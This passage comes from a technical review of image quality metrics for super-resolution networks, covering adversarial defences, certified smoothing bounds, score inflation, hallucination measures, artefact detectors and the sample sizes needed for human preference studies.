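The two attack columns may not be strictly comparable. An aware attacker can get around flipping by flipping the perturbation, which should bring the correlation back to about 0.45, its value with no filter. The correlation was 0.36 instead, so the aware tests probably used a harsher mix of attacks. The results also vary a lot between metrics and attacks, so small differences in the table mean little.

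Chistyakova and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared defences for the KonCept512 metric. Against a ten-step attack, shrinking the image to 80% raised the robustness score from 0.35 to 0.83 if the attacker didn't know about the resizing, but lowered it to 0.25 if the attacker did. Adversarial training gave 0.59 in both cases, because the defence is built into the metric being attacked. Combining adversarial training with a random crop gave 0.77 against an attacker who knew about the crop, and the metric agreed with viewers no less than with adversarial training alone.

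Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2025) later expanded the comparison to 30 defences and nine metrics, and their project page lists a viewer study with more than 60,000 votes.

### Certified bounds

The defences described so far can fail against a new attack. A certified defence sets a mathematical limit on how much any perturbation of a given size can change the score.

Median smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random Gaussian noise to each, scores them all and reports the median. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $r$ the length of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If $P_k$ is the score that a share $k$ of the noisy copies fall below, the median $m'$ after the attack must satisfy

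$$P_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)} \;\le\; m' \;\le\; P_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a perturbation half as long as $\sigma$, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy copies score below 57 and 69% below 62, no perturbation of that length can move the median outside the range from 57 to 62. In practice the metric estimates the percentiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

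The bound works because when the clean and attacked images are close, adding noise to each produces distributions of noisy copies that overlap heavily. Their scores therefore can't differ much, however the metric works internally.

Other certified methods sort scores into grades and choose the most common grade among the noisy copies. *Guardians of Image Quality* uses ten grades plus one at each end of the scale. These methods guarantee that the chosen grade will not change if changes to the image stay within a certain radius. They return no grade when the counts are too close, which happened for 5% to 10% of images.

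The guaranteed radius averages only about 0.19. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 512-by-384 colour image by one brightness level gives a perturbation of length 3.0. That is about 16 times the average radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover even this small change.

The methods did better in the tests than their guarantees require. Two that clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model before scoring had a correlation with viewers' ratings of 0.76 under attack and 0.78 without. However, these tests used only ten images per attack, and broad grades are designed to hide small changes. They also hide small real differences, which is a serious drawback when comparing two good enhancement networks. Running the metric many times for each image also takes much more computation.

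Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic BIQA*, apply median smoothing to no-reference metrics, which avoids the grades but not the repeated runs.

### Building resistance into the network

A network can amplify a small perturbation as it passes from layer to layer. Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, add a layer that cannot do this. The layer is orthogonal, which means that it acts like a rotation and preserves distances. For such a layer $H$,

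$$\|H(x+\delta) - H(x)\| = \|\delta\|$$

The new block first pools its input into a square and halves the number of channels, then applies the orthogonal layer. It goes near the end of the network because placing it at the start disrupted the features the metric had learned and lowered LinearityIQA's correlation with viewers' ratings from 0.93 to 0.77. The team then removed 10% of the weights and trained the network for five more rounds.

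The layers around the block can still amplify a perturbation, so the design gives no guarantee for the whole metric. The table shows the effect on three metrics. Each gain is the area under the curve of score gain against perturbation budget, so lower is better.

| Metric | Correlation with viewers | Gain, one-step attack | Gain, eight-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | 0.926 → 0.921 | 0.41 → 0.26 | 1.82 → 1.48 |
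| KonCept512 | 0.915 → 0.884 | 0.36 → 0.24 | 1.19 → 0.53 |
| TReS | 0.918 → 0.919 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.09 → 1.08 |

Meleshin and colleagues report a loss of correlation of under 1%, but KonCept512 lost over 3%, while TReS hardly changed. The block also nearly tripled LinearityIQA's scoring time before the team removed any weights. Adversarial training cut KonCept512's eight-step gain much further, to 0.08, but its correlation fell to 0.82.

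Adversarial training with adjusted labels looks much worse here than in the paper that introduced it, where KonCept512 kept a correlation of 0.91. Both teams trained on the same photographs, so the settings must matter a lot. A defence's results also deserve some caution when a rival team reports them.

### BiRQA and clean anchors

*BiRQA*, by Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), presents a full-reference metric with a new design and a different answer to the label problem. The metric compares the two images using four simple maps of structure, local information, colour and fine texture, which a small network combines at four sizes. The metric has 5.5 million parameters and scores about 15 Full HD images a second, roughly three times as many as TOPIQ, a leading rival.

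During adversarial training, half of the images in each batch stay clean and serve as anchors. Suppose an image was rated 6.0 before it was perturbed, and the nearest anchors are rated 5.8 and 6.2. The loss penalises the metric only if it scores the perturbed image below the worse anchor or above the better one, so the perturbed image doesn't need an exact label.

The team also proves a bound on the error within a batch:

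$$E \le a + g + v$$

Here $a$ is the largest error on an anchor, $g$ the largest gap in rating between an image and its nearest anchors, and $v$ the largest amount by which a perturbed image scores on the wrong side of an anchor. On a ten-point scale, $a = 0.1$, $g = 0.25$ and $v = 0.1$ limit the error to 0.45 points. But $v$ depends on the perturbations that the training attack found, so a stronger attack could produce a larger error. Unlike the bound from smoothing, this one doesn't cover every perturbation of a given size.

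The table gives correlations with viewers' ratings on KADID-10k, a set of artificially damaged images. The attacks had a budget of eight levels, and none of them was used in training. C&W searches for a perturbation by optimisation, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Metric | No attack | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | FACPA | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 46 min |
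| LPIPS with anchors | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 339 min |
| TOPIQ | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 352 min |
| TOPIQ with anchors | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 542 min |
| BiRQA | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 105 min |
| BiRQA with anchors | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 259 min |

Without adversarial training, BiRQA is only slightly more robust than LPIPS, so most of the protection comes from the training, not the design. A correlation of 0.60 under the strongest attacks is a big improvement but well below 0.94.

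The method assumes that a perturbation barely changes how an image looks. Some perturbations of eight levels are probably visible, so some perturbed images may deserve a score below their lower anchor.

### Would a defended metric be a safer training loss?

The tests above all start from a finished image and allow a limited change, whereas an enhancement network's ordinary loss sets no fixed limit.

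A smaller gradient should still help against faint patterns. In the earlier example, the ideal shift of one brightness level gained about 0.15. Halving every gradient entry would halve the shift and cut the gain to a quarter, or about 0.04. However, a developer who finds the metric now has little effect may double its weight in the loss, which would return the shift to one level and raise the gain to about 0.08.

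A useful metric cannot be completely insensitive to small changes. Suppose it gives a blurred photograph 0.3 and the sharp version 0.7, and no pixel value differs between them by more than 20 levels. If the blurred version is turned into the sharp one in 20 steps, each changing no pixel by more than one level, at least one step must raise the score by 0.02 or more. A defence can remove much of the sensitivity beyond that, but the metric still has to respond to visible sharpening. A network can keep sharpening after the picture has stopped improving, and training the metric to ignore small perturbations does not make it stop rewarding sharpening at that point.

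The failure against AdvCF supports the same conclusion, since adversarial training helped with the kinds of change it included, but those did not include global colour shifts. Enhancement networks can easily make such shifts, as the underwater results showed. A reward model such as FinPercep-RM, which is trained on the flaws of restoration networks, deals with visible faults more directly.

Purification is probably weakest when a developer uses the filter and the metric together as a training loss, because gradients then pass through both, as they do when an attacker knows about the filter. The 0.36 for flipping is therefore more relevant to training than the 0.71.

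*Guardians of Image Quality* and *BiRQA* cite the artefacts that Kashkarov and colleagues found as a reason to make metrics robust. But neither these papers nor the other studies of no-reference defences described here train an enhancement network on a defended metric. Kettunen and colleagues did train denoising and super-resolution networks in their work on E-LPIPS, but that is a full-reference metric, which gives a network less freedom to begin with. Researchers could fill this gap fairly simply by training the same network on a metric with and without the defence, trying several loss weights for each, and asking viewers to compare the results.

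Defences look more promising when the metric is used only to score results. If competition entrants train their models on the plain metric and the organisers score the images with an adversarially trained version, a faint pattern that exploits the plain metric should raise the score much less. This protection weakens once the organisers publish the adversarially trained version, because entrants can then train on it. Over-sharpened images could still score well on either version.

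## How can a real improvement be told from an inflated score?

The most reliable test is to show enough people the same pictures before and after a change, without telling them which is which, and count how often they prefer the new version. If the pictures also have to be accurate, the viewers need to see the originals. Scores on other metrics can be a sign of inflation but can't rule it out, because they correlate only weakly with viewers' judgments of the output of current networks.

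### How well metrics agree with viewers on current networks

DISRQAD, the rating set by Kukuzei and colleagues, covers 10,000 outputs of ten diffusion networks and 4,000 outputs of four older ones. The table shows its rank correlations beside those of Su and colleagues. Su and colleagues had at least 15 people choose the better-looking picture in each pair, using 312 scenes and seven networks, three of them diffusion models. They also computed correlations for SRIQA-Bench, an existing set of 1,000 rated outputs made from 100 pictures. A-FINE is a full-reference metric that allows for flawed originals.

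| Metric | DISRQAD, older networks | DISRQAD, diffusion | Su and colleagues, DIV2K | Su and colleagues, RealSR | SRIQA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.63 | 0.26 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| SSIM | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| LPIPS | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| DISTS | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| A-FINE | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| NIQE | 0.36 | near zero | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
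| MANIQA | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Every metric in the table does worse on DISRQAD's diffusion outputs than on its older ones, as did 60 of the 62 metric versions that Kukuzei and colleagues tested. The best existing metric, which has nine billion parameters, reached only 0.43 on diffusion outputs. The team's own small metric, adapted to super-resolution with SRIQA-Bench, reached 0.50. Simpler retraining on the same data had mixed results. It raised the full-reference version of TOPIQ from 0.40 to 0.44 on diffusion outputs but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.69 on the others. LIQE dropped from 0.28 to about zero on diffusion outputs.

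The no-reference metrics look much better on SRIQA-Bench, probably because it mixes five diffusion networks with five older ones. Viewers and these metrics both mostly favour the diffusion outputs, so a metric can correlate well with viewers there without being able to tell which diffusion outputs are better. PSNR tends to favour the older networks, which would explain its negative correlations. LPIPS and DISTS have correlations close to zero on RealSR, where Su and colleagues suspect that the originals are too poor to serve as a standard.

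Developers often need to compare outputs of a single network, and the agreement between metrics and ratings varies even more in these comparisons. The language-model metric Q-Align had a correlation of 0.71 with ratings of one diffusion network, PassionSR, but only 0.18 for DiT4SR. FinPercep-RM's developers tuned DiT4SR with several kinds of reinforcement learning, but the usual metrics were a poor guide to its quality even before anyone optimised it for them.

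Su and colleagues also checked how often a metric's top-scoring network was the one viewers liked best. For CLIP-IQA, the two matched 50% of the time on DIV2K and 38% on DRealSR, another set of real photographs. Choosing at random among the seven networks would match 14% of the time. Their own metric, RQI, matched 65% and 53% of the time. RQI is trained on pairs of damaged pictures to predict which looks better and by how much, so it can score an output above its original.

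### Misjudgement and exploitation

A metric can score a network inaccurately even if nobody tuned the network to it, so a low correlation is not evidence of exploitation. The ablations in *SRSR* are a good example. One component of that system switches off text guidance in parts of the picture that it can't match to any description. The table shows the effect of removing that component, measured on RealSR.

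| Metric | Better | Full system | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | higher | 26.40 | 25.27 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.272 | 0.301 |
| DISTS | lower | 0.209 | 0.225 |
| NIQE | lower | 5.86 | 5.50 |
| MUSIQ | higher | 62.88 | 69.91 |
| MANIQA | higher | 0.563 | 0.642 |
| CLIP-IQA | higher | 0.541 | 0.668 |

Across the ten versions the developers tested, the MUSIQ ranking was almost exactly the reverse of the PSNR ranking (rank correlation −0.94), and the version with the best MUSIQ score had the worst LPIPS. Blur can raise PSNR while lowering MUSIQ, but it normally makes LPIPS worse, and here LPIPS improved along with PSNR. In a separate comparison, two annotators preferred the full system to the network it builds on, even though that network's MUSIQ score was about seven points higher. Two annotators are a very small sample, but their preference agrees with the full-reference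 metrics.

None of the ten versions was trained on MUSIQ, so its high scores for the worse ones were errors in the metric, not exploitation. Using MUSIQ to choose a version would have exploited those errors.

To measure inflation in a network that did train on a metric, a researcher can compare it with the same network before that training. If the score rises by $\Delta f$ and the average viewer rating by $\Delta q$, then

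$$\text{inflation} = \Delta f - b\,\Delta q$$

where $b$ is how much the score usually rises for each extra point of viewer rating among networks that nobody tuned to the metric. Suppose $b$ is 10 MUSIQ points, and tuning raises MUSIQ by 7 and the viewer rating by 0.2. Better quality explains 2 of the 7 points, and the other 5 are inflation. A bias that affects both versions equally, such as a general preference for diffusion outputs, cancels out.

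The estimate of $b$ will be rough when the metric agrees poorly with viewers, so the calculation makes sense only as an average over many pictures. Extra training alone can improve a network, so the fair comparison is with a copy trained for the same number of extra steps without the metric.

### Measuring invented detail

No-reference metrics and viewers who see only the output cannot verify that its details are true. Two recent measures therefore test for hallucination directly by comparing the output with the original.

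*Hallucination Score* (Ren, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) counts a detail as hallucinated if it could not plausibly have been in the small input. Detail that merely differs from the original counts only as far as people would notice it as wrong, so a different arrangement of leaves is acceptable but feathers on a stone are not. GPT-4o receives the small input, the output and the original, and returns a score from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none) with a written explanation. On 276 outputs that 11 people also rated, GPT-4o's scores were about as far from the average human rating as an individual rater's were.

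They then scored the outputs of four networks on 3,000 images. MUSIQ had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the Hallucination Score, so images with higher MUSIQ scores tended to contain slightly more invented detail. The correlation was only 0.17 for LPIPS and 0.02 for DISTS.

Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, break the judgement into small questions. The language model Qwen3-VL lists things it can see in the original, such as objects, lettering, colours and textures, and writes a question and a short answer for each. It does the same for the output. The program then checks how likely the model finds each answer when it looks at either picture. Leaving out some thresholds, the score is

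$$H = \underset{\text{original's questions}}{\text{mean}}\big[\ell(I)-\ell(x)\big] \;+\; \underset{\text{output's questions}}{\text{mean}}\max\big(0,\; \ell(x)-\ell(I)-0.5\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's words, $I$ the original and $x$ the output. A lower score is better. Suppose a sign in the original shows an 8, and the model gives the answer "eight" a probability of 0.90 for the original but 0.12 for the output. That question adds $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.12 \approx 2.0$ to the first average. The first term detects lost or altered content, and the second detects content that the network added.

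To test the score, 200 people rated how much hallucination they saw in 540 outputs from six generative networks, with the original on screen. They were told to ignore differences in sharpness and noise. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the average ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with judged hallucination |
|---|---|
| MUSIQ | −0.01 |
| SSIM | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | 0.08 |
| PSNR | 0.16 |
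| CLIP-IQA | 0.17 |
| Distance between CLIP features | 0.28 |
| Ren and colleagues' prompt, given to Qwen3-VL | 0.54 |
| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+ | 0.66 |

VHA+ is a small network trained to predict VHA scores directly from the two pictures. It takes 17 milliseconds per pair, compared with 101 seconds for VHA. The team compared different settings for both measures on the same 540 outputs, so the last two figures may be slightly too high, but most of the other settings they list would still have beaten every other measure in the table. CLIP-IQA was never meant to measure accuracy, so its low figure is not really a fault, but a good CLIP-IQA score is almost no evidence that the details are true.

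Hallucination measures don't penalize blur, because a blurry picture contains no invented detail. Plain enlargement by interpolation scored 4.67 out of 5 on the Hallucination Score, while SeeSR, a well-known diffusion network, scored 2.99. Hallucination measures are therefore useful only together with a measure of how good the picture looks.

VHA+ scores can also be inflated. Ryou and colleagues trained a super-resolution network, VOSR, on a loss that combined VHA+ with MUSIQ, and its VHA+ score on RealSR improved from 0.93 to 0.64. That change is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six networks before the extra training. The VHA score, which VHA+ is supposed to predict, improved only from 1.02 to 0.95, about a sixth of the gap between the best and worst networks on VHA. PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS also improved a little, so the network probably did become more faithful, but much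 less than the change in VHA+ suggests.

### Checking with other metrics

The VOSR result shows how useful a held-out metric can be, even when it is closely related to the metric in the loss. Held-out metrics work best when their weaknesses differ from those of the loss metric, and poorly when both were trained on the same kind of ratings, as in the OARS experiments.

Shared data can also make a metric's own test results look better. Zhao and colleagues report that their metric, COMPASS, predicted people's choices on SRIQA-Bench most accurately. Some of its training labels came from a comparison model trained on DiffIQA, a dataset by the researchers who made SRIQA-Bench and A-FINE. The test is therefore less independent than it looks, though its pictures may well have been new to COMPASS.

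A more informative check is to vary the metric's weight in the training objective and see whether other measures keep improving along with the metric. Ren and colleagues did this when they tuned SeeSR with rewards that combined MUSIQ with a measure of closeness to the original. That measure compared features from the image network DINO in some runs and was the squared error between pixels in others. None of the rewards included LPIPS or the Hallucination Score.

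| Reward | MUSIQ | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Hallucination Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.67 | 23.68 | 0.319 | 2.99 |
| DINO features | 62.45 | 23.51 | 0.251 | 3.91 |
| DINO features, MUSIQ weight 0.01 | 63.81 | 23.63 | 0.250 | 3.97 |
| DINO features, MUSIQ weight 0.05 | 70.33 | 23.02 | 0.255 | 3.85 |
| DINO features, MUSIQ weight 0.1 | 73.36 | 22.81 | 0.266 | 3.61 |
| Squared error | 44.0 | 25.94 | 0.453 | 3.65 |
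| Squared error, MUSIQ weight 0.001 | 50.96 | 26.08 | 0.446 | 3.38 |
| Squared error, MUSIQ weight 0.005 | 75.0 | 25.63 | 0.435 | 1.61 |

With DINO features, increasing the MUSIQ weight from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the MUSIQ score by almost ten points but worsened the other three measures. The middle setting looks like a fair compromise because it beats the untuned network on every measure except PSNR.

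The last row shows the risk of relying on one full-reference and one no-reference metric. Compared with the untuned network, PSNR rose by 2 dB and MUSIQ by 6 points, so a developer who watched only those two would have concluded that the tuning clearly worked. But the Hallucination Score fell to 1.61, the worst in the table. That drop is large enough to take seriously, although nobody collected viewer ratings of these versions.

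LPIPS was much worse for the tuned network than for the untuned one (0.435 against 0.319), which should have raised suspicion, as it did when metric losses left coloured dots in video frames. But across the three squared-error runs, LPIPS improved slightly as the MUSIQ weight rose and the hallucinations got worse. It is therefore worth looking at the pictures even when LPIPS is stable, and especially when it gets sharply worse. LPIPS can also get worse because the new version looks better than a mediocre original.

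Scores above the ground truth are an even weaker sign, since ordinary adversarial training can also produce them. Su and colleagues made this check more useful by having people rate the originals alongside the outputs, which shows whether viewers also think the outputs look better.

### Artefact detectors

An average score can hide a small ugly patch, so some researchers train detectors to find such patches. Earlier detectors learned from masks that marked each region as flawed or fine. In *Prominence-Aware Artifact Detection and Dataset for Image Super-Resolution*, Molodetskikh, Malyshev and colleagues (2025) instead measured how noticeable each flaw is. They highlighted a region in an enlarged picture, showed it next to the original, and asked 30 people whether it contained a distorted object or texture. The share who said yes is the flaw's prominence. In an older dataset of 593 artefacts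 that experts had marked in a laboratory, 48% went unnoticed by most viewers.

Their own dataset has 1,302 examples from 11 networks. They used part of it to train a small network that combines three existing measures, including DISTS computed block by block, into a map of predicted prominence. The measures need a reference picture, so when there is no original, the detector uses the output of a fast, simple super-resolution network that produces softer pictures but few artefacts.

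The team then ran the detector on new outputs and asked people about the regions it found. At least half of the viewers confirmed 38 of its 99 finds. DISTS alone also had 38 confirmed finds, out of 108, so most of the benefit seems to come from using DISTS locally. LDL, a stricter detector, had 11 of its 12 finds confirmed but found far fewer flaws. Because more than half of the new detector's finds were unconfirmed, it is better for showing people where to look than for judging a network without human review.

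One of its three measures looks for small colour errors, so it might catch the coloured dots that metric losses can cause, but nobody has tested this. It isn't designed to catch convincing detail that is wrong. Molodetskikh and colleagues say they don't try to prevent such detail, and they warn that it could be critical for recognising faces or licence plates. An evenly sharpened picture may also go undetected, because no single region stands out.

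### How many comparisons are enough?

In a blind paired comparison, viewers see the old and new versions of a picture in random order and choose the better one. If the metric's score has clearly risen but viewers split evenly, the score is inflated, provided the study was large enough to detect a real preference.

Suppose viewers really prefer the new version 55% of the time. The number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish a preference $p$ from 50% is roughly

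$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For $p = 0.55$,

$$n = \left(\frac{0.980 + 0.418}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

Detecting a stronger preference takes far fewer comparisons, about 190 for 60% and 47 for 70%. A study with 385 comparisons would detect a 55% preference about half the time. If 780 comparisons came out exactly even, the 95% confidence interval would run from 46.5% to 53.5%, which would rule out a 55% preference.

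In practice, people who judge the same picture react to the same flaws, so their comparisons aren't independent. If $m$ people judge each picture and their answers have a correlation of $c$, the study needs $1 + (m-1)c$ times as many comparisons. With 15 people per picture and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, which brings the total to about 1,900 comparisons, or 125 pictures.

Su and colleagues had 312 scenes and at least 15 people per pair, so if they compared every pair of networks, they had enough data to detect a 55% preference between any two. Many studies of new training methods are too small for that. In the RefReward-SR study, 15 people judged 20 images. If everyone judged every image, that gives 300 comparisons for each pair of networks. Even if those comparisons were independent, the study would detect a 55% preference only about 40% of the time.

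A large study can still mislead if the developers pick the pictures, so the sample should be random. Viewing conditions also affect the results. Viewers see small differences much more easily when they switch between two versions in the same place than when the versions are side by side, and they may miss a faint pattern at normal size that is obvious when they zoom in.

The rating method also has to fit the claim. In a pilot, Kukuzei and colleagues had people rate 50 outputs with and without the original on screen. They chose to leave the original out because those ratings agreed better with people's choices in pairwise comparisons. That method suits a claim that pictures look better, but a claim that a network recovers real detail needs viewers who can see the original, as in the hallucination studies.

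### Should viewers come before metrics?

Yu and colleagues argue that they should, at least for pictures that people look at for pleasure. They attribute the focus on metrics more to incentives than to researchers. Reviewers look for better numbers, so teams work on raising scores when they could be improving pictures. They also show that the network people prefer depends on the kind of scene, which a single average hides. They would keep metrics for choosing between models and for quick tests during development, but they want future metrics to provide several separate ratings, with explanations, instead of one score.

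They also raise the main objections to human studies, which are slow, expensive and hard to standardise, and depend on preferences that vary between people, cultures and occasions. They accept these objections but reply that metrics are now used to decide questions they weren't built for.

Cost is a good reason to avoid collecting human ratings during development, when a team may test hundreds of versions, but a weak reason to omit them when making the final claim in a paper. The 1,900 comparisons in the example above are less than 1% of the number of ratings collected for DISRQAD.

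In the DISRQAD pilot, results from 13 ratings closely matched those from 20, which is encouraging for reproducibility. But the smaller sets probably contained some of the same ratings, so two separate groups of viewers would agree somewhat less. Publishing the pictures and every individual answer would let other teams repeat the analysis or add their own viewers.

Averaging more answers reduces random noise, and researchers can use control questions to remove careless participants. Molodetskikh and colleagues discarded every answer from anyone who got a control question wrong. More answers don't remove real differences in taste, though. If half the viewers love strong sharpening and half hate it, the average shows no preference, so a study should report the distribution of opinions as well as the mean.

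Models can exploit human ratings too. People who see only the output may rate a sharp, invented face above a blurry but accurate one. Training a model on such ratings for long enough would probably make it invent more detail. Showing the original image to at least some of the viewers would limit this.

Yu and colleagues don't extend their argument to medical scans, satellite images or scientific pictures, where accuracy matters more than appeal. A radiologist may find an enhanced scan clearer and still miss a tumour that the network has smoothed away. Developers in those fields need to test whether the enhanced images lead to correct decisions, because quality metrics and preference studies can't measure that.
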